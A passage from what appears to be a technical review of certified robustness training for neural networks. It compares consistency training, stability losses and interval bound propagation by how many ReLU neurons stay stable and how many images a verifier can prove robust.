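The stability loss requires bounds for every neuron at each training step. Liu and colleagues avoid computing these bounds. For each training input, they search the region around it for another input that changes the neurons' behaviour as much as possible, then train the network to behave more consistently on the pair.

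Checking whether two pre-activations have the same sign gives a yes-or-no answer with no useful gradient, so Liu and colleagues use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This measure can miss a sign change. If two neurons have pre-activations of 10 and −0.1 on one input and 10 and 0.1 on the other, the similarity is 0.9998 even though the second neuron has switched on.

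The researchers trained digit classifiers of three sizes with ε = 0.3 and gave α,β-CROWN 120 seconds per image. The table gives the average share of stable neurons and the share of images proved robust for the smallest and largest classifiers.

| Network | Training | Stable, ε = 0.2 | Proved, ε = 0.2 | Stable, ε = 0.3 | Proved, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 parameters | adversarial | 65.7% | 86.7% | 40.7% | 35.5% |
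| | stability loss | 25.2% | 79.0% | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| | consistency | 64.5% | 92.2% | 47.8% | 60.1% |
| 1.9 million parameters | adversarial | 10.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | stability loss | 4.3% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | consistency | 68.7% | 46.3% | 52.5% | 0.0% |

Consistency training gave the larger network far more stable neurons than the other methods did. At ε = 0.3, more than half of that network's neurons were stable, but the verifier proved no images robust. In the smaller network, 47.8 percent of neurons were stable, and the verifier proved 60.1 percent of images robust. With a similar share of unstable neurons, a larger network has many more binary variables.

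The results for the stability loss are hard to reconcile with those of Xiao and colleagues. Their digit classifier had about 101 unstable ReLUs at ε = 0.3, so about 98 percent were stable, and about 97 percent were stable even without the stability loss. The most likely explanation is that Xiao and colleagues also penalised weights and removed small weights and ReLUs, while Liu and colleagues seem to have tested the loss without these steps. If so, the table shows that the stability loss achieves little on its own, but it doesn't test the original combination.

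### Training on interval bounds

Certified training directly optimizes for provable robustness. Its basic form, interval bound propagation, computes interval bounds on the network's scores over an input region and trains the network to be correct even in the worst case those bounds allow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this technique as the core of all recent leading certified training methods.

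Training on intervals resembles applying an L1 penalty to each neuron's highest output in the region. With a range of [−1, 0.8], the example neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.8, and the next layer's bounds must allow for all of these values. Shifting the range to either [0, 1.8] or [−1.8, 0] would make the neuron stable, but the first would widen its output interval to 1.8 while the second would shrink it to zero. Training on intervals therefore favours neurons that are inactive throughout the region. Unlike an L1 penalty on outputs for the training input alone, it can keep lowering the input to a ReLU that already outputs zero there, until the upper bound over the region reaches zero.

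Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, observed this preference in trained networks. They count a neuron as inactive only if its upper bound is zero or less, so the neurons they count are provably stable and output zero. Cetin and colleagues tried to increase the number of zeros, but Shi and colleagues tried to limit it because inactive neurons block gradients and too many of them reduce the network's capacity.

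They added batch normalisation to every layer, which moves the centre of the bounds to zero before a learned rescaling. They also penalised having too many neurons in one phase and chose starting weights that keep the intervals from widening at each layer. With a common choice of starting weights, a layer with 32,768 inputs would make the intervals about 45 times wider. These changes shortened training on CIFAR-10 to 160 passes through the data, compared with 2,000 for an earlier method. The resulting network was provably right on 34.97 percent of test images at ε = 8/255.

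### Zeros and stable neurons in the same network

*Certified Training* (2022) measures phases both at single inputs and over boxes, on the same networks. For an image classifier trained with interval bound propagation, the average shares were:

| | Active | Inactive | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| At single inputs | 26.2% | 73.8% | – |
| Over boxes | 25.6% | 73.2% | 1.18% |

In this network, on average, about 99 percent of the neurons that output zero on an image were also inactive throughout the box centred on it. The network was less sparse than the language model that Cetin and colleagues trained without any penalty, where about 84 percent of activations were zero, so the close match between zeros and stable inactivity must come from training on boxes, not from an unusually large number of zeros.

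Stability is also measured separately for each box, so a neuron that is stably inactive around one image may be active around another. For regions around the same image, Das and colleagues found that a verifier could generally reuse more proofs with networks trained for provable robustness than with networks given ordinary or adversarial training.

Provable robustness doesn't require such extreme stability. *Certified Training* also introduces SABR, which computes bounds for a small box inside the region instead of the whole region. The network trained with SABR had about 37 percent more active ReLUs than the one trained on full boxes, almost as many as an adversarially trained network. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) reports that training on full boxes tightens the bounds more than robustness generally requires and lowers ordinary accuracy. Shrinking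 the boxes improved both ordinary and certified accuracy until the boxes were 40 percent of full size.

Most studies measure only one of the two properties. Cetin and colleagues counted zeros on about a million tokens, while Xiao, Chen and Liu and their colleagues counted unstable neurons over boxes around images. Nobody seems to have published both counts for a language model trained with an L1 penalty on its activations. A first test could look at a single feed-forward block, where each gate pre-activation *z* is an affine function of the block's input. The gate is therefore stable over an ε-box around that input exactly when the first-layer condition |*z*| ≥ ε‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub> holds. Checking this takes only one comparison per neuron and token, and would show how many of the 99 percent of neurons that output zero are also stably inactive.
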